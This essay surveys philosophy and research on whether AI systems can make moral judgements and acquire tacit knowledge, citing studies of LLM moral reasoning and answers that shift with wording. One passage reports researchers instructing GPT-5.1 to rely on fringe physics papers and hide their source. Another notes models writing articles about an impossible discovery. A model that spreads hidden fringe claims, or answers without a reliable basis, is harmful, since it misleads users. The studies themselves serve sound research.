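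Unlike Véliz, Collins does not think that whether machines can judge morally depends on consciousness. He imagines a conscious newborn that can read and whose only upbringing is the whole internet. Without anyone to tell it what to trust, he argues, it would not form a stable picture of the world or acquire a moral compass.

Developers do shape models' behaviour with example answers and human ratings, and they teach models to refuse requests such as those for bomb-making instructions. OpenAI also sent tens of thousands of pieces of text to a firm in Kenya, whose workers labelled the toxic ones. Collins calls this "retrospective socialisation", with programmers acting as surrogate parents. He regards it as a patch, and thinks a machine with a humanlike moral compass would have to grow up in a family.

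Training may supply more of what a family provides than Collins allows. Text contains a great deal about what people call cruel or unfair, the reasons they give, and how others react. It includes children's stories and advice to parents, so even primary socialisation leaves traces in it. Raw text does not indicate which of its many voices to follow, but human raters help narrow the range by rewarding some answers and not others, which is what Collins says a good family does.

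Ratings are a poor substitute for learning to tell the truth. Predicting text rewards a model for saying what people are likely to write. A parent teaching a child the word "rattle" can see the rattle, but a rater who does not know the facts may reward whatever sounds convincing. Developers can reduce the problem by checking answers against reliable sources or experimental results, but there is no list of correct answers for a conversation in a hospice.

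A child also learns by hurting people she loves, seeing their faces, and having to live with them afterwards. A model can be trained on descriptions of this, but no amount of text or rating puts it in that position. No one knows how much the order of learning matters, either. Collins thinks the basic sense of truth must come first, and developers could test this by training a model on a small, consistent body of material before anything else.

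Collins's evidence is also partly out of date. A referee who tried a later version of ChatGPT did not get the invented books, and Collins replied that he would want to know how the developers had fixed the fault. A follow-up article, *More problems of large language models*, sorts the failures into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to the models' sources of information. Six of the 13 are simple technical mistakes, which a family upbringing seems ill-suited to fix.

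Collins himself does not think the barrier is permanent. Researchers once raised chimpanzees among people to try to teach them language, with little success, and he thinks computers are better candidates. A machine would need to understand speech and recognise objects about as well as a physically disabled child, and he no longer considers that out of reach.

### What a moral claim is about

Whether a machine can make moral judgements also depends on what moral judgements are. This is a question for metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. The table illustrates four common views with the claim that lying is wrong.

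| View | What someone who judges that lying is wrong is doing | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Realism: there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion | Believing that lying really is wrong | Beliefs, and a reliable way to discover moral facts |
| Relativism: moral facts depend on a society's standards | Believing that lying breaks those standards | Good information about the society |
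| Expressivism: moral claims express attitudes | Disapproving of lying | Attitudes of its own |
| Error theory: moral claims try to report facts, but there are none | Believing something untrue | Beliefs, which would be no further from the truth than people's |

Relativism makes moral judgement look easiest for a machine, since a language model trained on what millions of people approve and condemn has much of the information it needs. If realism is true, a machine without feelings could be right about ethics, just as it could be right about the weather. But it would need a way to discover moral truths, and realists disagree about how people do this. If reasoning is enough, a machine that reasons well might discover moral truths that people have missed.

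McDowell thought reasoning was not enough for moral judgement. He compared values to colours, which are real but visible only to beings with the right kind of senses. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, whose argument Semler discusses, imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of everything she touches. She could say which things were red, but Rodogno thinks she would miss connections that depend on what colours look like, such as why some seem calming. He thinks someone without moral emotions would miss something similar about wrongness. Semler answers that the blind woman can learn that blue calms people and why, so she has the concept even if she lacks the experience.

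A device can measure light without relying on anyone's account of what they see, but nobody has an instrument that detects wrongness. A machine without moral feelings would have to learn from people's moral judgements, so it might have trouble identifying where most people were mistaken, as they once were about slavery. It could still find inconsistencies in those judgements, which is one way that people have corrected themselves.

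If expressivism is true, a machine with no attitudes could say "lying is wrong" without judging anything, as a parrot could. But an attitude need not be a feeling, since someone can disapprove of tax evasion for years and feel nothing about it most of the time. If disapproval is a lasting tendency to avoid something, criticise it and try to prevent it, a machine might have it. But if it requires the capacity to feel, Véliz is right that only a sentient being can judge.

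Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, thinks moral judgements are puzzling because they resemble both beliefs and desires. People try to get them right, as they do with beliefs, but the judgements also move people to act, as desires do. He looks for something similar in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to maximise a reward. In a standard version, the system estimates the value of being in a situation *s*:

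*V*(*s*) = *E*[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …]

Here *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards the system will receive at each step, *E* is the average over possible outcomes, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The estimate is like a belief because it can be wrong, and like a desire because it guides what the system does.

Sparks argues that this is still not a moral judgement, because the system cannot ask whether the reward is worth pursuing. People can always ask, "yes, but would it be right?" Someone who takes "right" to mean only "maximises happiness" has stopped asking that question, even if maximising happiness *is* right. Sparks thinks a system trained to predict human verdicts has the same problem, because it would copy the opinions of imperfect people at a particular time.

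Sparks applies the same test to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it by watching them. But at various times most people have preferred to keep others in subservient roles because of their race or sex, so even a machine that was certain what people wanted should be able to ask whether it was right to provide it. Current language models can readily write that question. To satisfy Sparks, their answer would also have to affect what they did, even when it conflicted with the goals they had learned. Nobody yet knows how to build such a machine reliably, though Sparks sees no reason to think it impossible. Some people would not want one, since it might disobey its owners for moral reasons.

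### Judging and being responsible

A machine might judge well without being responsible for its judgements. Someone who is responsible, as the word is used here, is answerable to other people, who may fairly praise, blame or punish them. Small children sometimes see that a rule is unfair before anyone would hold them fully responsible. People with good judgement can also avoid responsibility by giving advice anonymously.

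Several arguments against moral machines are mainly about responsibility. Véliz says her more important objection to calling an algorithm a moral agent is that if everyone blamed the algorithm, nobody would blame the people who designed it, bought it or failed to supervise it. Locking a robot in a cell would only be for show, because the robot does not value its freedom. These are good reasons to keep people accountable, but they are not evidence about whether the algorithm's decisions are good or what it bases them on.

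The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that accounts of responsibility usually describe people whose actions have clear and direct consequences, and that technology complicates this. If an autonomous weapon killed a civilian through an unforeseeable mistake, blaming the commander or the programmers might be unfair. Sparrow raised this problem in 2007 as an objection to such weapons. Véliz replies that algorithms are tools and that people are responsible for the tools they make and use. This reply works well for careless design, but less well when everyone involved took reasonable care.

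Others would give machines some part in practices of blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so useful ones should be able to interpret and respond to human blame. A robot that changed its behaviour when blamed would be safer than one that did not. Blaming a robot for this purpose is a form of correction, but most people think blame also implies that someone deserved it. Semler goes further and argues that an agent without consciousness could deserve praise for helping someone because helping was right, even if it took no pleasure in the praise.

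If the nurse repeats a sentence that a program suggested, the daughter can still ask her why she said it. The hospice can discipline the nurse, and she may feel remorse if it was the wrong thing to say. This is true even if the program's moral judgement is better than hers. She would then have good reason to follow its advice but would still have to answer for it, and if the advice turned out badly, the hospice would have to decide how much blame she deserved for following it.

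## What machines have learned of knowledge people cannot state

Much of what the nurse knows when she decides what to tell the daughter is tacit, and Dreyfus and Denning both expected computers to have trouble acquiring such knowledge. Researchers can now test that expectation on systems that learn from examples. The results differ across Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge: relational (which could be stated but has not been), somatic (held in the body) and collective (held by a community).

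### Rules nobody wrote down

Collins's laser builders are a clear case of relational knowledge, and Collins and Thorne explain what the builders were missing. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram stood a capacitor about the size of a car battery on the bench, the natural place for it, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a group that had a working laser copied the group's practice of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode. This kept a connecting wire short, and a long wire opposes the sudden pulses of current that the laser needs. A builder could copy the arrangement without knowing this. The explanation appeared in print only later, and a language model could then learn it from text, as a student could.

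Networks also learn rules that no one has spelled out for them. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Davies's tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program such as Cyc has explicit knowledge because it uses stored statements. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever happens inside. For example, the behaviour of a network that tells cats from dogs might fit the rule that pointed ears mean a cat and, equally well, the rule that slit pupils do. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if some structure inside it implements the rule and causes the behaviour, even though nobody can simply read the rule off the system.

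Davies set three conditions. In outline, *semantic description* requires that people can describe the system's inputs and outputs by their meaning, as when a question about the Eiffel Tower gets the answer "Paris". *Syntactic structure* requires that the inputs have a feature that corresponds to that meaning and affects what the system does. *Causal systematicity* requires that all the answers that fit the rule share an internal cause. Block's look-up machine would fail the third condition because each reply comes from a separate entry. Davies denied that neural networks met the conditions, but Budding argues that today's language models can meet them because of their design.

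Her main example is an experiment that Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They located what seemed to be a model's representation of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and changed it to place the tower in Berlin. The model then answered related questions to match, and when asked about walking to the tower, it mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate. Since one change affected many answers, a single structure probably produced them, as causal systematicity requires. In 2021 Geva and colleagues had found parts of a network that responded to recognisable patterns, such as television series or ranges of time.

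Budding calls this evidence preliminary. A successful edit shows that altering one part can change the answers, but the original fact might also have been stored elsewhere. Philosophers also dispute whether such a structure counts as knowledge. Budding notes that knowing the capital of France seems to require some concept of France and of a capital.

A more serious difficulty in applying her argument to the nurse is that anyone can say where the Eiffel Tower is, so the experiment shows a network holding in tacit form something that people can state. Grammar is a better example, because most English speakers say "the keys to the cabinet are" without being able to give the rule, and language models have learned to do the same. Linguists can state the rule, however, so this is still relational knowledge. Budding distinguishes a weaker sense of "tacit", in which what a system has learned takes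 hard work to find and describe, from a stronger one, in which no one could describe it even in principle. The experiments she discusses are evidence only of the weaker kind.

Something closer to the stronger kind may exist in systems that play games or prove theorems. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, observe that the best of these decide which moves or steps to try by using learned valuations that no one can state, while an exact checker tests only the result. (Their paper also promotes a memory technology of their own.)

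### How much of a preference people can put into words

Editors recognise a gripping story and mathematicians an elegant proof, though both may struggle to say what makes it so. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of such a preference a written description can capture. They collected 317 million judgements that people had already made in real life about 2.8 million texts in programming, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. Programmers had accepted or rejected changes to shared software, conferences had chosen which papers to publish, a television show had broadcast some sketches and cut others, and readers had voted for jokes. The researchers built 42 prediction tasks from these judgements.

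They treated each preference for a text *X* as a sum of four parts:

*P*(*X*) = *V*(*X*) + *A*(*X*) + *T*(*X*) + *ε*(*X*)

*V* is what a program can check. For a research paper, this might include whether its experiments are reproducible. *A* is what people can describe but a program can't check, such as whether the paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. *T* is what judges share but nobody has put into words, perhaps the elegance of the presentation. *ε* is personal taste and chance.

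To estimate the parts, Spangher and colleagues compared three predictors. The first used only programs, for example to count how many software tests a change repaired or broke. The second also used written criteria, which a language model applied to score each text. The third and most powerful was a language model that they trained directly on the texts and the verdicts. The unstated part, *T*, is how much better the third predictor did than the second.

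That difference would mean little if the researchers had simply overlooked some good criteria. They therefore used four automatic methods to search for criteria, over repeated rounds, and estimated the value of what the search had missed. Their estimate borrows from the way ecologists count animals. If nearly every fish in today's net already carries a tag from an earlier catch, few untagged fish remain in the lake. Similarly, let *G* be the improvement from the latest round of searching and *μ* the chance that the next criterion proposed will be new. The value still missing should be at most

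*G* × *μ*/(1 − *μ*)

plus an allowance for rare criteria that are unusually valuable. Suppose the last round improved predictions by one percentage point, and one proposal in ten was new. The missing criteria would then be worth about 0.11 of a point, apart from the allowance. The researchers also tried to remove misleading clues, such as the time of day when someone posted a joke.

In programming, mathematics, journalism and law, programs and written criteria accounted for at least 85 per cent of the preference. In creative writing and peer review, they accounted for between 61 and 85 per cent. The paper puts humour in this lower group but elsewhere calls it highly articulable. Part of the preference was unstated even in subjects with objectively correct answers, and this part ranged from 8 to 26 per cent across the mathematics tasks. The unstated part tended to appear when work was new,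 surprising and clearly written.

These figures leave out any part of human taste that none of the three predictors could capture, so they do not measure how much of it a machine has learned. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the unstated part is tacit knowledge, because they have ruled out only some of the other explanations. For example, people might have been able to state a criterion that the scoring model could not apply. The researchers tried scoring models of several sizes and kinds, but this explanation is hard to rule out completely.

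Still, the design tests Denning's claim about encoding quite directly. The trained model received the same sort of examples as the search for criteria, and learned things from them that the search could not put into words and that nobody had to articulate first. Much of the rest could have been stated all along, and the automatic search did so, as one would expect of relational knowledge.

The researchers also found that a model of people's preferences lost some of the unstated part when they made it give more weight to stated criteria, but giving more weight to the unstated part did not make it lose the stated criteria. This matters in practice because developers increasingly train language models against written principles and scoring guides. A hospice assistant that learned from a checklist for difficult conversations might satisfy every item and become worse at whatever the checklist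 left out.

The gap in relational knowledge is closing, and more examples of the same sort should narrow it further. It may never close completely, because people keep inventing practices that no one has yet described. Collins and Thorne make this point about science, where a model that depends on text will always be somewhat behind the newest laboratory work.

### Skills of the hand and eye

More text seems much less likely to supply somatic knowledge. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's and language models' ratings of several thousand words on features such as how pleasant a thing is, how much people experience it through touch, and how much they use their hands or feet with it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features that have little to do with the senses or movement, less close on sensory features, and least close on features involving movement. Models also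 trained on images were closer to people on visual features.

People can state ratings, so this study measured how well text conveys bodily experience and did not test bodily skill. A person who cannot ride a bicycle may still rate the word "bicycle" correctly. But the effect of images suggests that models lack the right kind of data and might need recordings of touch and movement to improve on the other features.

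Robots can learn physical skills from human demonstrations. In one common method, a person steers a robot's arms through a task many times, and a network learns to predict the motor commands from the camera images and joint positions recorded at the same time. Nobody writes down how to fold a towel, and the person who demonstrates it need not be able to explain it. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a robot trained partly in this way. It tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not been trained in, though it still made mistakes.

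Mistakes add up quickly in physical work. If a robot gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and a job has 100 steps, its chance of completing the job without an error is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

It can do better only if it detects its errors and recovers from them. Recovery is hard to learn from demonstrations by people who rarely make mistakes, and a new home presents situations that no demonstration covered.

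The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a more fundamental criticism in 2025, arguing that humanoid robots will not learn dexterity from videos of people or from people steering them, because these methods capture very little of what hands feel. Engineers had been recording sound and images for decades before neural networks learned from the recordings, but they have no comparable experience with touch. If Brooks is right, a robot will not learn from more video how firmly to hold a frightened man's arm. His argument does not rule out that a robot with much better skin could learn this from data nobody has yet collected.

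Scientists who work with their hands have similar doubts. *Beyond the Desk* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 of them in fields that included nuclear fusion, cell biology, robotics and primate research. All had heard of tools such as ChatGPT, and most used them at least occasionally, mainly at a desk for programming, planning or writing, and seldom at the laboratory bench or in the field.

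Some of the skills described in the interviews are somatic in Collins's sense. Researchers who make fuel capsules for fusion experiments adjust them with precision tools, partly according to whether a capsule "feels" right. Hou and colleagues think even video would not capture this. A neuroscientist holds a wire thinner than a human hair in position while building implants for rats. Robotic arms can already measure out liquids, but they are expensive and inflexible, so most university laboratories do this by hand.

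Other examples depend less on the body. One researcher can tell apart about 15 chimpanzees that look alike to other people, and says that computer vision is still far behind on the complicated data he collects. This is a visual skill, like recognising a face, and more photographs might well be enough to teach it. A cell biologist said AI could not plan a whole experiment because it didn't know how the rooms and equipment in her laboratory were connected. That is relational knowledge, which she could tell it, though there is a tedious amount to tell.

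Some of the scientists' reasons for avoiding AI have nothing to do with tacit knowledge. Clean rooms ban phones and laptops. A neuroscientist who has trained a rat for months and then operated on it for ten hours would lose all that work if bad advice killed it, so he weighs the time AI saves against the harm it does when it is wrong. Another laboratory considered using a machine to place organoids, which are tiny, fragile pieces of tissue grown from cells, beneath a microscope, but decided that a person was more reliable. If a pipette falls on the floor, a person sees at once that it is contaminated and that their gloves may be too. Some jobs there also come up only once, so it isn't worth training a machine for them.

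Hou and colleagues collected scientists' opinions and did not test any machine. The scientists mostly had chatbots in mind, many were early in their careers, and the interviewers could not watch the most delicate work as it happened. People often underestimate what a machine could learn from data they have never seen collected. But the interviews show how varied physical work is and how rarely anyone records it in a form a machine could learn from.

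Machines therefore seem furthest behind in somatic knowledge. They are catching up on tasks such as tidying a room, where cameras and joint sensors capture most of what matters. Tasks that depend on touch require a different kind of data, and more of the kind engineers already have will help only a little.

### Knowing what to ignore

One of the fusion scientists told Hou and colleagues that judging a measurement's quality was often a question of whether it was acceptable, with no clear right or wrong. Members of a field learn such standards from one another. Collins and Thorne think language models lack this collective knowledge, and their main example is the fringe paper that gravitational-wave physicists chose to ignore.

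The paper's author was a university physics professor, and Collins had sent it to a small group of specialists. Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time, and the standard detectors measure them by bouncing laser light along tubes that contain almost no air. The paper claimed that these detectors could not work the way physicists believed. It looked respectable, and one of the specialists said of its author, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but none of them intended to follow it up.

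Collins put together eight reasons, seven from the physicists and one from his own understanding of how science works. The table groups three that concern the author and, for each, adds a written trace that a machine might use.

| Reason for ignoring the paper | Written trace a machine might use |
|---|---|
| Scientific training had directed the physicists' attention elsewhere | What specialists cite and what they leave out |
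| Something about the style was wrong | The wording, compared with that of many accepted papers |
| They had never heard of the journal | How often specialists cite the journal |
| They had never heard of the author or seen similar work by him, and he had achieved little in science | The author's publications and citations |
| The journal's authors formed a small circle who cited one another | The pattern of citations |
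| It was a typical attack on relativity, and physicists considered that argument over | Earlier attacks and the replies to them |

Collins and Thorne call these judgements almost entirely tacit. Physicists learn to make them largely through conversation in small groups of experts, and language models take no part in those conversations. Collins and Thorne accept that someone could build an index of how much a journal's authors cite one another, but they doubt that anyone could say where to draw the line. They admit that their own paper might fall on the wrong side of it because it cites Collins so often.

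Yet the physicists did state most of their reasons when Collins asked, so by his own definition that part of their knowledge was relational. A network can also learn from thousands of papers that specialists did or did not take up, without anyone drawing the line for it. Spangher and colleagues trained their model on such evidence, including conference decisions and citations, and peer review was one of the fields where it most outperformed the written criteria. They also found that the unstated part grew with the number of people whose judgements went into a verdict (with a correlation of 0.46), and suggested that this fits Collins's account of collective knowledge. A less interesting explanation is that many votes average out individual whims, which leaves more for a trained model to predict. Either way, the model learned something of what a community values without belonging to it.

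Collins and Thorne have a better objection to relying on written traces, which is that a measure of what specialists usually accept would rule out anything really new. The physicists knew about this danger, and one mentioned "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein". They sometimes consider a wild idea because of who proposed it, as they did when Joe Weber, who founded the field, claimed that an older kind of detector was enormously more sensitive than anyone had thought.

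Scientists can lose such credit. In an account published by LSE, a researcher recalls asking physicists what they thought of a paper Weber published in 1996. Its finding would have merited a Nobel Prize if true, but the researcher could not find anyone who had read it. Some said they had, then turned out to be thinking of another paper. A model trained on journals would encounter Weber's paper alongside the others, with little evidence that it had gone unread except perhaps a lack of citations.

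Collins and Thorne did not test how a language model would handle the fringe paper. Their argument about the paper rests on how physicists and models get their information, and their tests of models asked about other things. They asked eighteen models whether vaccines cause autism, and all correctly said no. Collins and Thorne expected this result because that question is settled in print. For a question that nobody had discussed in print, they invented a variation on a famous puzzle.

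In the original puzzle, named after the television host Monty Hall, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, one containing a car and two containing goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other boxes to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch. The contestant should switch, because the first choice had a 1/3 chance of being right and the remaining box therefore has a 2/3 chance of holding the car. In the new version, a few survivors play the game "after the apocalypse".

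In April 2025 Collins and Thorne put this version to 20 language models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. All of them advised the contestant to change boxes, and most of those that mentioned the apocalypse said it made no difference. But a survivor of an apocalypse may well want milk or meat more than a car with no petrol. The contestant's original box holds a goat with probability 2/3, so anyone who wants a goat should keep it. All ten people whose replies the researchers accepted raised the possibility that the goat might now be worth more.

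The comparison between people and models was not quite even. The researchers rejected four of the 14 human replies, two because they gave no explanation and two because they got stuck on the original puzzle. Several of the models came from the same company and had probably been trained on similar data. A model could also have recognized the point about the goat but treated the question as one about probability, since the puzzle nearly always is. Asking the models what the contestant ought to want could test this.

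Collins and Thorne predicted that models would solve their puzzle within a year or so of publication, because people would discuss it online or developers would correct the answer by hand. They think an earlier variation became easy in the same way. In 2023 ChatGPT advised contestants to switch even when the doors were glass and the car was visible. Later versions got it right, but on this view they seemed cleverer only because people had written more about the problem.

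One of Collins's own tests counts against that explanation. He tried another version in which the doors were opaque but the goats had left droppings on the way into their boxes, and ChatGPT answered perfectly. Probably few people had discussed this version online. Collins and Thorne say that how ChatGPT did it "remains a puzzle". The obvious possibility is that it had learned something general about clues to where the car is. GPT-6 Astra's results on unpublished games support this possibility, though those games require little knowledge of what people want.

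Later, in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) came closer to the original case by asking several models to write up a discovery for a leading physics journal. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had supposedly detected a neutron star ten times as massive as the Sun orbiting a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. No neutron star can exceed about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models noticed the error. None noticed that the system's waves would be too low in frequency for LIGO to detect.

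A physicist would have stopped at the first sentence. But the researchers had asked for an article, not whether the discovery was possible, so some models may have recognised that it was impossible and written the article anyway. That would be a different failing, which research summarised in Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) calls a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not there is a reliable basis for doing so. According to that research, people learn at home and at school when to admit that they are unsure.

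Collins and colleagues then tested how treating fringe papers as authoritative would affect a model's answers. They made two altered versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and gave each ten papers from viXra, a website for physics outside the mainstream. One set was about gravitational waves and the other about the fine-structure constant, a number important in atomic physics that no accepted theory can predict. The researchers instructed the altered versions to rely on these papers, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. On the fine-structure constant, they gave the unaltered GPT-5.1 between 6 and 10 and the altered version zero or close to it. The altered version's answers included the claim that the constant could be derived from the best way to pack spheres.

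This shows how easily someone could build a fluent source of bad physics. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject, and nobody had to retrain the model. It shows less about whether a model can recognise fringe science, because the instructions forbade the comparison that would have exposed it. The more relevant result is that the standard version got high marks without having been socialised among physicists. Collins and colleagues attribute those marks to the dominance of mainstream physics on the internet. That is probably right, but it also means that text can convey much of what a community believes.

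Models have sometimes missed much plainer signs that a paper is unreliable. University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors* describes a 2025 study in which researchers asked models about the quality of retracted or discredited papers, and the models failed to mention those problems. A retraction is a public notice, so recognising one takes no tacit knowledge. According to Khedkar's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, Mike Thelwall, who co-wrote the study, agreed that researchers could repeat it with more powerful models. Physics World's *In the age of AI we must double down on the skills* recounts another case, in which researchers in Gothenburg invented a disease in 2024 and described it in two papers posted online. Chatbots repeated the disease as real, even though the researchers had thanked a colleague at Starfleet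 Academy and stated that the whole paper was made up.

These results show that the models read carelessly, which better training might fix. They are weak evidence for Collins's deeper claim that some judgements come only from life in a community. The fringe paper doesn't settle that claim either, because it is only one paper, judged by a few physicists who all said no, and no one has given a model the same choice. A fair test would give physicists and a current model the same set of new papers, some sound, some wrong and a few eccentric but promising, and ask which deserved a week's work. The interesting cases would be the papers that physicists disagreed about and that later turned out to matter.

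It is hardest to judge how much collective knowledge machines have learned. They have acquired much of what communities have settled and written down, and will acquire more from further text of this kind. Text is least useful for knowledge that is still taking shape in conversation. Collins and Thorne can imagine placing a model that understands speech among gravitational-wave physicists, to learn from their talk as Collins did over 45 years. They think that, like Collins, it would still lack the general training in physics that comes first. They also see a danger in letting models learn from speech in general, because groups of scientists control who takes part in their discussions, but nobody would control what such a model heard.

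The staff of the nurse's hospice are a smaller community of the same kind. They know which consultant tends to be too hopeful, which families say they are fine when they are not, and what a colleague means by "comfortable" at the end of a shift. Hardly any of this is in the records. A system that read only the records might learn which patients were likely to die soon and still miss what everyone on the ward knew about the daughter. If it listened to the staff for a year, it might learn much of that too, but no one has published such a trial.

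## How well language models judge moral cases

Moral judgement is easier to test than a ward's unwritten knowledge, because researchers can write a case down and ask a model what someone should do. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing tests for focusing on whether the model's answer matches people's. A match is evidence of moral performance, but it doesn't show moral competence, which requires the model to give the answer for the right reasons.

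In a *Nature* paper in February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities discussed how to test for moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026) explains their argument with help from one of them, the philosopher Joshua May. Freire and colleagues trace the distinction between competence and performance to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from her use of it on a particular occasion. A tired speaker can make a grammatical mistake in a language she knows perfectly, and a tourist who doesn't know the language can read out a flawless sentence from a phrasebook. Moral tests can likewise underrate a competent system or overrate an incompetent one.

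One of the three difficulties that Haas and her colleagues describe is the *facsimile problem*. Models are trained on the well-known dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a good answer may copy someone else's reasoning. They recommend new cases that a system relying on resemblance to familiar ones would get wrong. One of their cases involves artificial insemination and, in UAB Reporter's summary, "a father becoming his own half-brother". Such a system might condemn this as incest.

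*Moral multidimensionality* means that many considerations can bear on a case at once, while other details make no difference. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week doesn't matter. Tests should therefore vary both relevant and irrelevant details. Advice about what to tell the dying man's daughter should change if he turns out to have weeks to live, but not if she is wearing a different coat.

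The problem of *pluralism* is that moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life, so no single set of correct answers works for everyone. Haas and her colleagues suggest a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Freire and colleagues describe a related worry, that a model can produce arguments from several incompatible moral outlooks without consistently following any of them.

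May does not believe current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. He and his co-authors want better evidence before anyone lets a model make decisions such as who receives an organ transplant. A system that responds to the right considerations is more likely to keep performing well in untested cases.

### What readers prefer

An early favourable result came from GPT-4, now several generations old. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 68 introductory philosophy students to explain why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Five were moral offences, such as a robbery at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers chose the best student answer for each act and paired it with GPT-4's first answer. Then 286 American adults compared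 the answers in each pair on ten qualities, without knowing that a computer had written any of them.

The computer's lead on each quality was the number of pairs in which a participant preferred its answer minus the number in which they preferred the student's. Someone who chose the computer five times, the student twice and neither three times would give the computer a lead of three. The median lead was three for intelligence, two for rationality and for agreement with the answer, and one for virtue, fairness, trustworthiness and seeming to come from a better person. There was no clear difference in compassion, bias or emotion.

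Only seven participants suspected that a computer had written some of the answers. Once the researchers told them, 80 per cent of participants identified the computer's answer in more than half the pairs. So GPT-4 did not pass for a person, possibly because its answers seemed too good.

The cases in that experiment were easy ones, such as whether armed robbery is wrong, so it mostly compared explanations of verdicts that people already accepted. Danica Dillion and colleagues set a harder test in a study published in 2025. As The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports, they compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes "The Ethicist" column in *The New York Times*. The 900 people who rated the advice found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, and saw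 no significant difference in nuance. In an earlier part of the research, raters also preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants, though the differences were small.

Ordinary readers' ratings have some value because morality has no agreed answer key, and people often recognise a good reason that they would not have thought of themselves. But readers also respond to fluent writing. GPT-4's answers in the 2024 experiment were about a quarter longer than the students', and many participants mentioned length and word choice when explaining how they had identified the computer. A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference to style. In *A moral Turing test*, 153 people read judgements by humans and by two old GPT-3.5 models, and their agreement with a judgement also depended partly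 on who they thought had written it.

Developers also train models on human ratings, so models should be good at producing answers that people rate highly. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and suggests that doubters try a moral problem on one of the best models. This is a reasonable way to find out how good a model's answers can be, but one answer to one version of a question does not show whether a slightly different version would have produced the opposite answer.

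### Answers that depend on the wording

In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. The typical model answers no when asked whether the person should leave the call to help, and also when asked whether they should stay on the call rather than help. Either answer might sound sensible alone, but they contradict each other.

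*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, first compared how 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 dilemmas. In nine of them, self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, as when a household decides whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than the people in these cases. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than the people did. Two further experiments, with 474 and 491 new participants, confirmed this *omission bias*, the second using everyday problems from Reddit. They also showed that most of the models, unlike the people, tended to answer no however the question was worded.

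Omission bias may be reasonable, since many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a cautious adviser who knows little about a situation has some reason to recommend leaving things alone. The bias towards answering "no" is much harder to defend, because rewording the question can reverse the advice even when the situation is the same.

Cheung and her colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. A version of Llama 3.1 without that training did not show them, and neither did a version that researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier said in an interview for *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) that asking people how good they find a model's responses is not enough to detect such biases. The four models are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but Maier's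 criticism of relying on ratings still applies.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences could not be upheld. Haas and her colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

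*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* distinguishes a bias towards an option's position from a bias towards its label. Researchers can correct for position by presenting the options in both orders. Suppose a model chooses to save a car's passenger in 80 per cent of trials when that option comes first, and in 40 per cent when it comes second. Its average preference is

(80 + 40)/2 = 60 per cent

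and the order moves the result by 20 points either way. The average is a fairer measure of what the model tends to choose. It does nothing for a user who asks once, in one order.

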